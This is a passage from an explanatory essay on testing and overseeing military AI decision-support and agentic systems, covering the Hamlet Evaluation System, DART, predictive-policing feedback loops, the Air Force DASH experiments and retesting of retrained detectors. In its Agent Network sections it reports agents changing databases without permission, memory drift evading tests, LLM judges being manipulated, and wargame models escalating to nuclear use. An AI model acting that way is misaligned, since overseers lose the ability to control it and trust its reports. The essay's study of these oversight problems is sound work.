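A second team can find out whether a site rejected as a target was a depot or a market. But if software recommends sending a battalion to a northern bridge and the commander agrees, nobody can find out how the battalion would have fared at the southern one. Sending it south a month later would not answer the question, because the enemy will have responded to the first choice.

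The results of a deployment also come late and have many causes. If the town beside the northern bridge stays quiet for three months, the battalion may have deterred an attack, or the enemy may have run short of fuel or never meant to attack there. Even a perfect record of events would not settle which explanation is right.

Simple comparisons can even make useful deployments look harmful. Suppose an army puts garrisons in the 40 towns that its software rates most at risk and leaves 120 others without troops. Over six months the enemy attacks ten of the 40 (25 per cent) and 12 of the 120 (10 per cent). A model trained on these figures could learn that garrisons attract attacks. But if the enemy would have attacked 20 of the 40 towns had they not been garrisoned, the troops halved the number of attacks there. The figure of 20 is not in any record, and later checks cannot recover it.

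Parts of the advice are easier to judge. If the software predicts that the battalion will arrive by six in the morning with half its fuel, staff can check both predictions the same day. Two older American systems show how much such checks matter.

### Grading the hamlets of South Vietnam

In 1967 the United States began using the Hamlet Evaluation System to measure how far the South Vietnamese government controlled the countryside. Each month, American district advisers graded more than 12,000 hamlets on 18 indicators. Nine covered security, such as guerrilla activity and the strength of the local militia, and nine covered development, such as schools and clinics. Grades ran from A, the best, to E, with a separate category for hamlets under Viet Cong control. A computer combined the results, and officials counted people in A, B and C hamlets as "relatively secure".

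Averaging could hide the security grades, which mattered most. If an A is worth five points and an E one, a hamlet with nine Ds for security and nine Bs for development averages three points, a C. Its people would count as relatively secure although every security indicator was poor.

Critics also doubted the grades themselves. An adviser might be responsible for dozens of hamlets and could not visit them all every month. Few advisers spoke much Vietnamese, so they relied on interpreters and local officials. They were also grading a programme they worked on, for superiors who wanted to see progress. At the end of 1967 the system classed about two thirds of the population as living in relatively secure areas, and a few weeks later the enemy launched the Tet Offensive. The grades had given little warning of the offensive, though it mainly struck towns and cities and so did not prove the hamlet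 grades wrong.

In a campaign that began in November 1968, officials used the grades to choose about 1,000 contested hamlets and set out to raise them to at least a C within three months. They used the same grades to measure the campaign's success. Some grades would have risen anyway, because a hamlet that gets an unusually bad grade one month, perhaps from a gloomy adviser, tends to get a better one later. Troops could also raise a hamlet's security grade for as long as they stayed there.

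In 1970 officials revised the system so that advisers answered factual questions and a computer turned the answers into grades, using weights the advisers did not see. This made it harder to steer a hamlet towards a particular grade, but the answers still depended on how well the adviser knew the place.

The revised system accidentally let researchers estimate what would have happened under a different decision. The computer rounded each hamlet's score to a whole grade, which air planners considered when choosing where to bomb. Two hamlets with almost identical scores, such as 3.49 and 3.51, could therefore receive different grades and different amounts of bombing. The economists Melissa Dell and Pablo Querubin compared such hamlets in *Nation Building through Foreign Intervention* (2018) and found that bombing had increased Viet Cong military and political activity. Officials looking only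 at the bombed hamlets could easily have taken that activity as a reason to bomb more.

A commander can sometimes create a similar comparison deliberately. When software rates two districts equally and only one company is available, the commander can toss a coin to decide where to send it, and staff can track what happens in both districts. One pair proves little, but 40 pairs might reveal a large effect. The districts need to be far enough apart that the enemy doesn't just move from one to the other, and a commander shouldn't use this method when he believes a town in either district is about to be attacked.

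### Moving an army to the Gulf

After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the United States had to move an army to Saudi Arabia. Hedberg (2002) recounts how Ted Kral, a programme manager at the technology company BBN, thought of using AI to help plan how to move people and equipment from Europe. This led to the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART). Developers built a working prototype in eight weeks and delivered it to US Transportation Command as the fighting began in January 1991, according to *Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool*. That was too late to shape the first months of the deployment.

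Victor Reis, then director of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, claimed that DART repaid the agency's 30 years of investment in AI within a few months. His own agency had supported the project, but the claim is plausible because the problem was enormous and planners could check many of the answers.

The Military Airlift Command scheduled the Desert Storm airlift with another new system, ADANS, which it developed with Oak Ridge National Laboratory. According to *Scheduling the Operation Desert Storm Airlift*, a typical mission took three days, visited at least seven airfields and cost $280,000. The command averaged more than 100 missions a day, so about 300 had to be under way at any time. A plan for 130 missions a day would need about 390 aircraft in use at once. Software can compare that number with the available fleet and, if the fleet is too small, reject the plan before any aircraft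 takes off.

Such a system also gets useful feedback. If it predicts that a tank company will reach port on Tuesday and the company arrives on Friday, the error is three days, and staff can look for the cause, such as a broken crane or a missing train. Thousands of movements can each provide a correction like this. The hamlet advisers had no such feedback, because nobody could observe a hamlet's true grade and compare it with theirs.

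A plan can satisfy every constraint and still send the tanks to the wrong place. DART could help planners find out whether a division would arrive by a certain date, but its success is little evidence that software can judge whether the division should go there.

### Patrols that confirm their own routes

Records can mislead even when every entry is true. Suppose an army has 100 patrols a week to divide between two districts, and happens to start with 60 in East and 40 in West. In both districts, one patrol in ten encounters an incident. The army records incidents only where patrols go, so on average the record shows six a week in East and four in West.

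If software divides the next week's patrols in proportion to those incidents, the split will on average stay at 60 to 40. Each week the record will seem to justify that split, even though the districts are equally dangerous.

Chance can also push the split much further. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models the process as drawing coloured balls from an urn. Each ball stands for a past incident. The colour drawn decides where the next patrol goes, and each new incident adds another ball of that colour. If the urn starts with six balls for East and four for West, the paper's formula implies that about one run in four will settle with more than 70 per cent of patrols in East, and another one in four with West ahead. More data will not reveal that the risks are equal, because the software keeps collecting it in the proportions already set.

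The split widens steadily if the rule favours whichever district has more recorded incidents. Suppose staff move five patrols to that district each week. The table shows the average result.

| Week | Patrols, East and West | Recorded incidents | Incidents per patrol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 and 40 | 6 and 4 | 10% and 10% |
| 3 | 70 and 30 | 7 and 3 | 10% and 10% |
| 5 | 80 and 20 | 8 and 2 | 10% and 10% |
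| 9 | 100 and 0 | 10 and 0 | 10% and unknown |

By week nine, the record contains ten incidents in East and none in West, so a commander who sees only the totals would think West is safe.

Even under the proportional rule, a small real difference between districts also upsets the balance. Ensign and colleagues prove that if the rates are 10 and 11 per cent, the process eventually sends every patrol to the second district. They also simulated two neighbourhoods in Oakland, California, using estimates of drug use. The neighbourhood with more estimated drug use should have received 56.7 per cent of the police, but the simulation ended up sending all of them there.

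The remedy is to correct for patrol effort by dividing incidents by patrols. In week one this gives 10 per cent for both districts, so the software would move to an even split. Ensign and colleagues get the same effect by randomly discarding records, with more discarded from the places that police visit most. With a 60 to 40 split, the software keeps 40 per cent of East's six incidents and 60 per cent of West's four, or 2.4 from each on average. In their simulations, this brought the allocation close to the true rates, though the results remained noisy for PredPol, a commercial policing program.

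The correction works only if both districts have some patrols. In week nine, West has no incidents and no patrols, so staff cannot calculate a rate. Even five patrols a week would meet no incident in 59 per cent of weeks, so staff would have to combine many weeks before drawing a conclusion. Reports from residents can supply some of the missing information, but in the urn model they reduce the distortion without removing it, and in a war people may be afraid to call.

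The correction also relies on an assumption that fails in war. Ensign and colleagues assume that the underlying crime rate stays the same wherever the police go, but insurgents may attack patrols because they are there, or move away from them. Incidents per patrol would then partly measure how the enemy reacts to soldiers, which may differ from the danger to the people who live in the district.

### The DASH experiments

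Newer software drafts whole plans, which the military calls courses of action. In 2025 the US Air Force tested such tools in Las Vegas in three experiments called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Software teams had about two weeks to build tools alongside the officers who would use them. The Air Force then compared people working with and without the tools. It reported that in the first round the tools cut decision time to a seventh without adding mistakes.

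In the second round, seven teams built tools to match available weapons to identified targets. The 711th Human Performance Wing, part of the Air Force Research Laboratory, collected data on the operators' performance and workload. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) says the software was about as accurate as people and generated 30 times as many options. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

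Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme, was more cautious. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) quotes him as saying that people took about 16 minutes to write three plans and the software wrote ten in about eight seconds, but that some of the software's plans were not viable. The errors were subtle, such as choosing a sensor unsuited to the weather. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasts his remarks with the enthusiastic press release.

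Both accounts can be true. If 30 per cent of plans are faulty whether people or machines write them, three human plans contain about one bad plan and ten machine plans contain three. At that rate, 6,000 solutions would include 1,800 bad ones, and an officer who spent a minute on each would need 100 hours to review an hour's output. According to the official account, one change to an algorithm would have raised its share of valid recommendations from 70 to more than 90 per cent, but this was a projection.

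The third round, in September 2025, came closest to deployment planning. The tasks included moving aircraft to other bases, long-range strikes, and problems in space and cyber operations. Operators came from the United States, Canada and Britain. According to *Human-Machine Teaming in Battle Management*, an account from the military's news service, DVIDS, people took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans were viable and tactically valid. The tools took under a minute, and the best of them reached 97 per cent.

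That comparison sets the best tool against typical human performance. If each of the seven tools had a 90 per cent chance of getting any given plan right and wrote 33 plans, there would be about a two in three chance that at least one scored 97 per cent or better by luck. A fairer test would pick the best tool in one round and measure it again on new problems. The human figure is also unusually low, and the comparison doesn't show how well the same officers would plan with two hours instead of 19 minutes.

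The Air Force organised the experiment and published the results itself. Its team reported no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant output. Breaking Defense (2026) called the third round a stark contrast to earlier tests, which had produced subtle errors. But the simulation did not fully include weather, the subject of the general's example, and staff added effects such as airfield closures by hand. The tasks also differed between rounds, so the figures don't establish that the software improved.

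Users were still impressed. Elizabeth Frost, a research psychologist at the laboratory, told the Dayton Daily News (*Air Force advances AI tools*) that the tools were imperfect but operators preferred them to their current methods. A participating officer described some outputs as "about 80% solutions" that gave her a good starting point. A draft that needs correction may be adequate for her purpose, as long as she has time to correct it.

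The Air Force continued the series with a larger experiment in May 2026. It reported faster decisions while it was still analysing the data, according to *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment* (Host, 2026). ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* describes a further round in which a Space Force officer led the crew, and reports that developers designed the framework so that successful tools could move to classified networks for operational use. None of these experiments could show whether a plan rated viable would have worked against a real enemy.

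### Parcels, ammunition and proposed systems

In *Beyond Targeting*, a 2026 CSET study, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco concentrate on problems closer to DART's. They propose two systems, one for ammunition supply and one for daily air planning, that would assign vehicles or aircraft to deliveries much as parcel companies do. They estimate that allocating aircraft, which now takes 12 to 18 hours, might take a few hours including review. They expect software to help most when a late change affects the rest of a schedule, because people struggle to work through all the consequences in time.

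Many of these answers could be checked. In one of the study's examples, a squadron has two suitable aircraft and two available pilots, but the system doesn't know whether the pilots are qualified to use the required weapon. A telephone call can settle that, and adding the qualification to the database would prevent the same mistake from happening again. But unlike parcel companies, military forces face an enemy who studies their routes, a difference acknowledged in the study.

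Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also warn that staff may stop checking information because they assume the system has already done so. Commanders may cut planners after seeing how fast the software works. The study proposes trying the tools in exercises and real operations so that engineers can learn from users. That feedback should be much more likely to reveal a wrong ammunition count than to reveal that another division needed the ammunition more.

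Research on software that would plan a whole operation has produced even fewer measured results. Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, propose a design that would interpret orders, predict what the enemy might do, and generate and compare plans. They note that public evaluations of complete systems are limited, partly because of secrecy. They also warn that a wrong prediction of the enemy's plan can undermine everything based on it. The system's plans could therefore differ from one another and still all fail because of the same wrong prediction.

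### Learning from simulated wars

Simulation seems to solve the problem of not knowing how a rejected plan would have turned out. A program can send a simulated battalion to the northern bridge, then restart from the same position and send it to the southern one. It can repeat this thousands of times without killing anyone, and a learning system can adjust its choices after each run.

But the system learns to succeed under the simulator's rules, as Wiener warned of war games. Suppose the simulator gives a convoy a 2 per cent chance of ambush on a valley road. After 10,000 runs, the observed rate will probably be within 0.3 percentage points of that figure. If the real enemy notices the convoys and starts ambushing one in five, the simulated rate will be precise but only about a tenth of the real one.

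The Air Force wants much richer simulations. In November 2025 it asked companies for systems in which AI agents would represent "every entity" in a war game and react to events as they happened. A year later Eliahu Niewood, who directs its studies and analysis division, said that even for American forces the fog of war "is not something we really know how to incorporate". *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) reports his suggestion that AI personas of commanders and operators might help. Simulating China is harder still, because it has not recently fought a major regional war that the United States could observe.

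Experiments with language models give reasons for caution about such personas. In a 2024 study, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared 214 national security experts with simulated players in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The two groups broadly agreed but differed significantly in particular actions. Telling the models that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the results. Giving a simulated general a detailed biography might therefore have little effect on the general's decisions.

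Another 2024 study, by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, put language models in charge of eight imaginary countries. All five models they tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons in the simulation. Both studies used models that developers have since replaced, so their rates are weak evidence about current systems. Park and colleagues describe more recent simulations in which frontier models played opposing national leaders. They take the results as evidence of strategic reasoning, but a model's account of an enemy's likely response can be convincing and still be wrong.

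The physical parts of a simulator are the easiest to test against reality. Developers can compare predicted travel times and fuel use with those of real exercises. They can also vary the assumptions they cannot check, such as how the enemy will respond. Suppose plan A succeeds in 80 per cent of runs if the enemy counterattacks at once and in 30 per cent if the enemy waits, while plan B succeeds in 60 and 55 per cent. A system trained only against an enemy who counterattacks at once will recommend A. If the two responses are equally likely, B is slightly better, averaging 57.5 per cent against 55. The commander needs to see all four figures, because a single score for each plan would hide how much the recommendation depends on a guess about the enemy.

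## Testing a corrected system before use

Engineers also use simulations and recorded cases to test a correction before anyone relies on it. Suppose developers have used 2,000 pictures of surplus trucks labeled "civilian" to retrain the detector that mistook the farmers' trucks at the vegetable market for military ones. Someone now has to decide whether the new version is good enough to replace the old one.

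### The order of the tests

Testers should run the tests that need the fewest resources first, so that a bad version fails before it takes up flying hours or analysts' time. They begin by running the old version on the original drone video to confirm that it still gives the trucks a military score of 0.82. If it doesn't, they have the wrong version, the wrong video or the wrong explanation of the error, and a good result from the new version wouldn't show that the correction worked.

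Corrections are harder to test in software built on language models, because it can give different answers to the same question. If an agent wrongly recommends a market as a target in 30 per cent of identical runs, five runs in a row will avoid the error about one time in six, even if nobody has corrected anything. Testers need to know how often the old version fails before they can tell whether the new one fails less often.

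They then check the fix. Suppose the new version gives the trucks in the video a military score of only 0.10. That is encouraging, but if developers used the same video for retraining, the model may have memorised it. A better test uses trucks that developers kept out of the retraining, filmed at other markets and from other angles. Testers should also run the whole system, since the outdated database entry could keep the market on the target list even if the detector works.

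To look for regressions, which are new errors caused by retraining, testers run both versions on the same archive of old cases. Suppose the old version gets 1,900 of 2,000 pictures right and the new one gets 1,920. Retraining could have fixed 20 errors and caused none, or fixed 60 and caused 40. In the second case, someone has to look at the 40 pictures. A commander might accept new errors on army trucks under canvas, but nobody should release a version that has started mistaking ambulances for military vehicles. Rare objects also need a separate test, because a version that mistakes one ambulance in ten for a military vehicle still has a 12 per cent chance of getting all 20 ambulance pictures in a small archive right.

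The next test uses conditions that are new to the model, such as fog, snow, a different district, burnt-out vehicles, or trucks disguised by a team playing the enemy. Military programmes have long measured a technology's maturity on a scale of readiness levels, from 1 for a basic idea to 9 for a system proven in operation. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) points out that an AI model can reach level 7, a prototype working in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. The scale was meant mainly for hardware, which usually fails in predictable and repeatable ways.

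After that, the analysts who will use the new version try it on realistic cases. Suppose the old version was wrong in 4 per cent of its recommendations and analysts caught half of the errors, so 2 per cent got through. If the new version is wrong in only 3 per cent, but analysts trust it more and catch only a fifth of the errors, 2.4 per cent will get through, and the more accurate model will lead to more wrong strikes.

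Lawyers review the version last because they need the results of the other tests. They have to decide whether it still does what they approved, in the places and against the kinds of target they had in mind. If the version fails at any stage, developers change it and the tests start again from the beginning, because a change made to protect ambulances may bring back the error with the farmers' trucks.

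### Three thousand clean trials

A version that makes no errors in testing may still make them in use. If its true error rate is p, and the trials are independent of one another, the chance of n trials without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.00. For small values of p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the bound is about 3/n. With 300 clean trials, testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below 1 per cent. To show that it is below 1 in 1,000, they need about 3,000 clean trials. One error in the test raises the number of trials needed to about 4,750, and two errors raise it to about 6,300.

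Even a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 may be too high for some purposes. At that rate, a detector that scores 10,000 civilian vehicles a day would mark ten of them as military.

Such a test takes more work when the truth of each case is harder to establish. If an investigator needs three hours to find out what a site really is, 3,000 sites will take 9,000 hours, or more than four years of one person's work. Browne and Bailey also expect that AI may need thousands of simulated sorties or test cases, where a physical system might need few. They accept that this slows a programme down and costs money, but argue that failures in combat would cost more.

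Counting pictures instead of independent trials makes a test look much stronger than it is. Suppose the 3,000 pictures come from 30 flights of 100 pictures each. Pictures from one flight share the same light, the same road and often the same trucks, so errors tend to cluster. Statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent trials as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where n is the total number of pictures, m is the number per flight and ρ measures how closely results from one flight resemble each other, from 0 for no resemblance to 1 for identical results. If ρ is 0.2, the 3,000 pictures are equivalent to about 144 independent trials, and the upper bound is 2.1 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent.

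Testing repeated attempts causes a similar problem. If developers submit ten versions, each with a true error rate of 1 in 1,000, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one will complete 3,000 trials without an error. An overseer should therefore ask how many versions failed before this one passed, and the final test should use cases that the developers have never seen.

### Why last month's trials may not count

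The upper bound applies only to cases like the ones in the test. Suppose the new detector misidentifies 0.05 per cent of civilian vehicles in clear weather and 2 per cent of them in fog. Last month only 2 per cent of the pictures were foggy, so the overall error rate was 0.09 per cent, just under 1 in 1,000. If 40 per cent of next month's pictures are foggy, the rate will be 0.83 per cent, about nine times as high, although the detector has not changed. Testers can calculate the new rate in advance if they have recorded results separately for each kind of weather.

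Trials cannot show how often a system will err on something that was missing from the test. Suppose a detector makes no errors in 3,000 trials, which seems to rule out an error rate of 0.1 per cent or more. The front then moves to a district where traders cover their trucks with green tarpaulins, and the detector mistakes one in five of these trucks for a military vehicle. If they make up a tenth of the traffic, they alone raise the error rate to 2 per cent, 20 times the rate that the trials seemed to rule out.

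Developers can find out how quickly a score goes out of date by testing on records in the order they arrived. For example, they can train a version on everything up to the end of March, then measure its error rate in April, May and June. If the rate rises from 1 per cent to 2 and then to 4, a good score will probably last weeks rather than months. An enemy who deliberately changes his methods could make it go out of date sooner than the records suggest.

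### Published accuracy figures

The best-known accuracy figures for Maven are out of date, but they show how an average can hide poor performance in some conditions. According to Military Times, Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 put Maven's accuracy in identifying objects at roughly 60 per cent, against 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent. A commander who knew only the average would have expected about twice as many correct identifications in those conditions as Maven made. Military Times doesn't break the figures down by type of object or type of error, so a reader can't tell whether Maven recognised tanks better than trucks, or how often it missed objects rather than mislabelling them.

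In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence officer, told Defense One that an experimental Air Force targeting AI was right about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions, though its confidence rating was 90 per cent. He blamed the training data, not the algorithm.

When a model is well calibrated, about nine in ten of the detections it scores at 0.9 are correct. Calibration matters because staff often use scores to decide which detections a person should look at. A rule that hid every detection below 0.8 would have hidden few of the Air Force program's mistakes, because the program gave them high scores.

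A field trial with 20 cases could have exposed such a large fault. Among 20 detections at 90 per cent confidence, a well-calibrated model gets about 18 right, while this one would have got about five. Showing that errors are rare takes thousands of cases. The trial has to use pictures from the field, because a model can easily pass a test drawn from the same unsuitable collection as its training data.

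Neither figure describes current software. The military has since replaced many of the models in Maven, and the Air Force program was an experiment. Most newer numbers don't measure accuracy. Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a House committee in May 2026 that Maven and a related data platform had helped American forces strike more than 13,000 targets in the war with Iran and had shortened the targeting process. This shows how much the military used the software, but not how often it was right. In March 2026 Ihor Matviyuk, the director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets on his front because they are camouflaged. This is a practitioner's estimate for a different kind of system, but it comes from a current battlefield and suggests that hidden targets are still a serious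 problem.

### Agent Network

A test of a detector has to cover only one model and one kind of answer, but Agent Network, which the Pentagon announced on 25 June 2026, will have many AI agents working together. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* says that the agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds. The Pentagon's digital and AI office leads the project with the American commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America. The project builds on work by Palantir and by Lumbra, whose software coordinates AI agents.

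The announcement says that Agent Network does not select or strike targets on its own and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. It also promises "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and fielding, but does not describe the tests.

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) asked whether anyone can keep such a promise with current methods. The researchers collected 240 testing practices from 26 public documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and interviewed about a dozen specialists. For each practice, they identified what it assumes about the system being tested and considered whether an AI agent would meet that assumption.

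They organise their answer around the assurance case, which consists of a claim that a system is acceptable, the evidence for it, and an argument connecting the two. For the truck detector, the claim might be that in clear weather the new version marks fewer than 1 in 1,000 civilian trucks as military. The evidence is 3,000 trials without such an error. The argument has to give a reason to expect that results from last month's archive will hold for next month's trucks. According to Richard and colleagues, the argument is the weak part for AI agents. Testers can run every required test and record the results accurately without having good reason to believe that the agent will behave the same way in use.

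### Eight weakened assumptions

The table lists the eight assumptions that Richard and colleagues identify, with examples adapted from their paper.

| What established tests assume | How an AI agent can weaken the assumption |
|---|---|
| Testers can sort behaviour into classes and try a sample from each | Two transfers of units look alike, but one leaves the main attack without a screening force |
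| Testers know what information the system will receive | The agent decides during use which sensors and databases to query |
| The connected tools and systems stay the same | An ally's system joins the network after the test |
| Repeated runs are independent draws from a stable process | Each step affects the next, so small early differences can grow |
| Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | The agent's memory changes its behaviour without a new release |
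| The objective stays fixed | The agent reorders priorities, and a misread order looks the same as a response to new intelligence |
| Tests of the parts are a guide to the whole | Supply, strike and surveillance plans are each sound but assume different troop positions |
| A person can supervise the system | Recommendations come faster than an officer can review them |

Several of these difficulties arise because an agent carries out a long series of steps. If each of 20 steps has a 99 per cent chance of being right, and errors are unrelated, all 20 will be right only 82 per cent of the time. In practice the errors are often related, because later steps build on a wrong result early on. An agent can also do something dangerous along the way, such as changing a database entry without permission, and still reach an acceptable final answer, so testers who grade only final answers will miss it.

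Combining models can produce failures that neither model shows alone. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker who used two models together got unsafe output 43 per cent of the time, compared with less than 3 per cent for each model separately. The experiment involved a deliberate attacker and did not test a military planning system, so the percentage does not apply to such systems. But the result is a good reason to test the assembled system as well as its parts.

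### Evidence that ages

In the paper's example of a test result going out of date, an agent maintains a picture of the sea around a group of warships. When the officer on watch changes, the agent passes on its observations and inferences without distinguishing between them. The stored inferences affect what it does next, but they did not exist when testers examined it. Because the version number has not changed, nothing in current practice would prompt a new test. Erasing the agent's memory would restore the tested system but remove the feature officers use it for.

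An agent in a targeting cell might similarly have stored the line "trucks before dawn in this district are usually farmers". Richard and colleagues describe several ways to investigate such a change, most of them experimental. If the military has recorded everything the agent received from its tools and models, engineers can replay a bad recommendation without the live systems, once with the stored line and once without it.

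Testers can also keep a frozen copy of the agent from the day they approved it, and regularly give the same cases to the copy and the agent in use. Suppose the two disagree on 40 of 500 cases after six weeks. Testers then need to run the frozen copy twice to see how often it disagrees with itself. If it does so on 35 cases, the 40 disagreements are little evidence of change, but if it does so on five, the agent has probably changed. The agent in use may have learned something true about the district, so somebody still has to check which of the two is right in the disputed cases.

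Deleting a bad note from an agent's memory may not undo its effects. The agent may have included the note in a summary or passed a conclusion based on it to another agent, and no current method reliably finds all such copies. A simpler precaution is to clear the memory at fixed intervals and rerun the standard tests on whatever the agent is allowed to keep. This loses some of the benefit of memory but limits how far the agent can drift from the tested version.

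### Narrower claims

Richard and colleagues conclude that public evidence does not support a broad claim such as "this agent gives sound advice to commanders". They propose ten narrower claims that testers might be able to support once the methods mature.

Three of these claims concern the agent's purpose and permitted actions. Testers would define a limited role and set of conditions, judge the agent's individual steps as well as its final answer, and have software check its most serious actions against written rules before the agent carries them out. Three more concern changes over time. Testers would need to be able to tell a real change in behaviour from ordinary variation, find its source, and correct the agent before the mistake matters. The other four apply to groups of agents. Testers would have to measure how the group behaves as a whole, observe the messages between agents, trace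 an error to where it began, and detect abilities or goals that appear only in the group.

Checks against written rules seem the most promising because they don't depend on understanding why an agent attempts an action. For example, software can enforce a rule that no agent may change the target database without an analyst's approval by blocking every unapproved attempt. But software can check only precisely written rules like this one, not instructions such as "follow the commander's intent."

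The idea of defining a limited role comes from self-driving cars. Makers state the roads, weather and speeds they designed a car for, and test it within those limits. This is harder in war because the enemy will try to create conditions outside the limits. Judging individual steps is laborious, so developers often use another language model to do it. Richard and colleagues report that such judges can be manipulated. In one study, changing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions increased a judge's false positives by up to 90 per cent. They recommend using these judges to decide what people should look at, rather than to certify a system.

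One proposal is to assign an expiry date or condition, and a responsible person, to each claim that testers cannot prove. An approval might then lapse after 60 days, or as soon as the agent gains access to another database. Some evidence is available only after a system is in use, so the decision to keep using it must be revisited as that evidence comes in.

The paper acknowledges limits in its evidence. It infers the weaknesses from descriptions of agents and test methods, not from tests of an agent used for command. Secret programmes may already have solved some of the problems, and many of the proposed methods come from papers that have not yet been peer-reviewed. The paper also leaves aside whether people can supervise agents effectively. Its argument about memory is still convincing without an experiment, because a test cannot cover what an agent stores afterwards. It is unknown how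 often this causes serious errors in a real headquarters.

### What the rules require when a system changes

Rules on testing generally depend on someone recognising that a system has changed. Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets guidelines for reducing the probability and consequences of failures, and calls for regression testing after a change to confirm that critical safety features still work. A variant of an approved autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets differ substantially from the original's. The directive does not cover decision-support software, so none of this would apply to the truck detector.

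On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the defence secretary to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending in late July and argued for clearer definitions rather than a complete rewrite. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline. Congress may also set its own rules, since a Senate committee has approved provisions on AI and autonomous weapons, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

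Decision-support systems may also begin to initiate actions rather than only recommend them. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, covers a new chapter in the targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026. The chapter describes future systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them, and says that future wars may require completely autonomous systems. It also calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not provide them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a person is always involved in critical operational decisions. If a later version of a decision-support system did initiate actions, the old test results would no longer apply, even if very little code had changed, because those tests assumed that a person would act on each recommendation.

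American test manuals give more practical instructions. In December 2024, the Pentagon issued one on operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. However, Richard and colleagues found that in the documents they reviewed, regression testing starts when someone declares a new software release. They found no method for retesting a system whose behaviour has changed without a new release.

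MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that a Pentagon instruction in force since 8 September 2026 treats code written by AI as unverified. A person must approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions, and the code must go through the same or similar review and security testing as code written by hand. Teams must also record which models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test the software. These records should help an investigator trace a bad change, but the instruction covers writing code and does not set a pass mark for a retrained detector.

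In Britain, JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence policy from November 2024, makes named senior officers responsible for how their organisations use military AI. The policy covers AI systems throughout their life, so it still applies to a model that developers retrain during service.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, also requires member states to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be illegal in some or all circumstances. Britain has joined the treaty, while the United States has not but reviews its weapons under its own policy. Article 36 does not specify whether a retrained model counts as new. The International Committee of the Red Cross advises states to repeat the legal review when a modification alters a weapon's function. But a government can argue that target-recommending software is not a weapon, or that a better detector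 has the same function as before.

Reviewers can avoid some of this argument by deciding beforehand which changes will require another review. For the truck detector, these might be a new class of target, use in a new region, or a rise in the share of civilian vehicles it marks as military. A lawyer can apply the list without judging whether an adjustment to millions of weights amounts to a new weapon.

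Recent American policy for counter-drone systems is moving toward fewer repeated reviews. A memorandum that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026 bars the armed services from repeating a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Legal reviews should take no more than ten days once the reviewers have the information they need, and approvers must use test results that another part of the government has already accepted. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth has since issued a corrected version of the memorandum.

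Reusing earlier test results makes sense for a radio or a gun that has not changed since its last review. With software that learns, someone has to examine the new version to find out whether a change is material, and regression tests are the best way to do that. If officials reused old results for a targeting system because its developers said an update was minor, they could skip the tests that would show the update was material.

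### Cuts to the Pentagon's test office

The Pentagon now has fewer people to ask these questions. Its Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation oversees the armed services' tests of major weapons. According to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025), the testing office was created in response to concerns that the services were not testing weapons adequately and that Congress was not getting the information it needed.

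On 27 May 2025, Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the Pentagon's operational testing office, limiting it to 30 civilians and 15 military staff and ending its contractor support within seven days. The office could ask for contractors again after 60 days. In his memorandum, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that the law did not require and that slowed the delivery of weapons to troops. He also wrote that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year.

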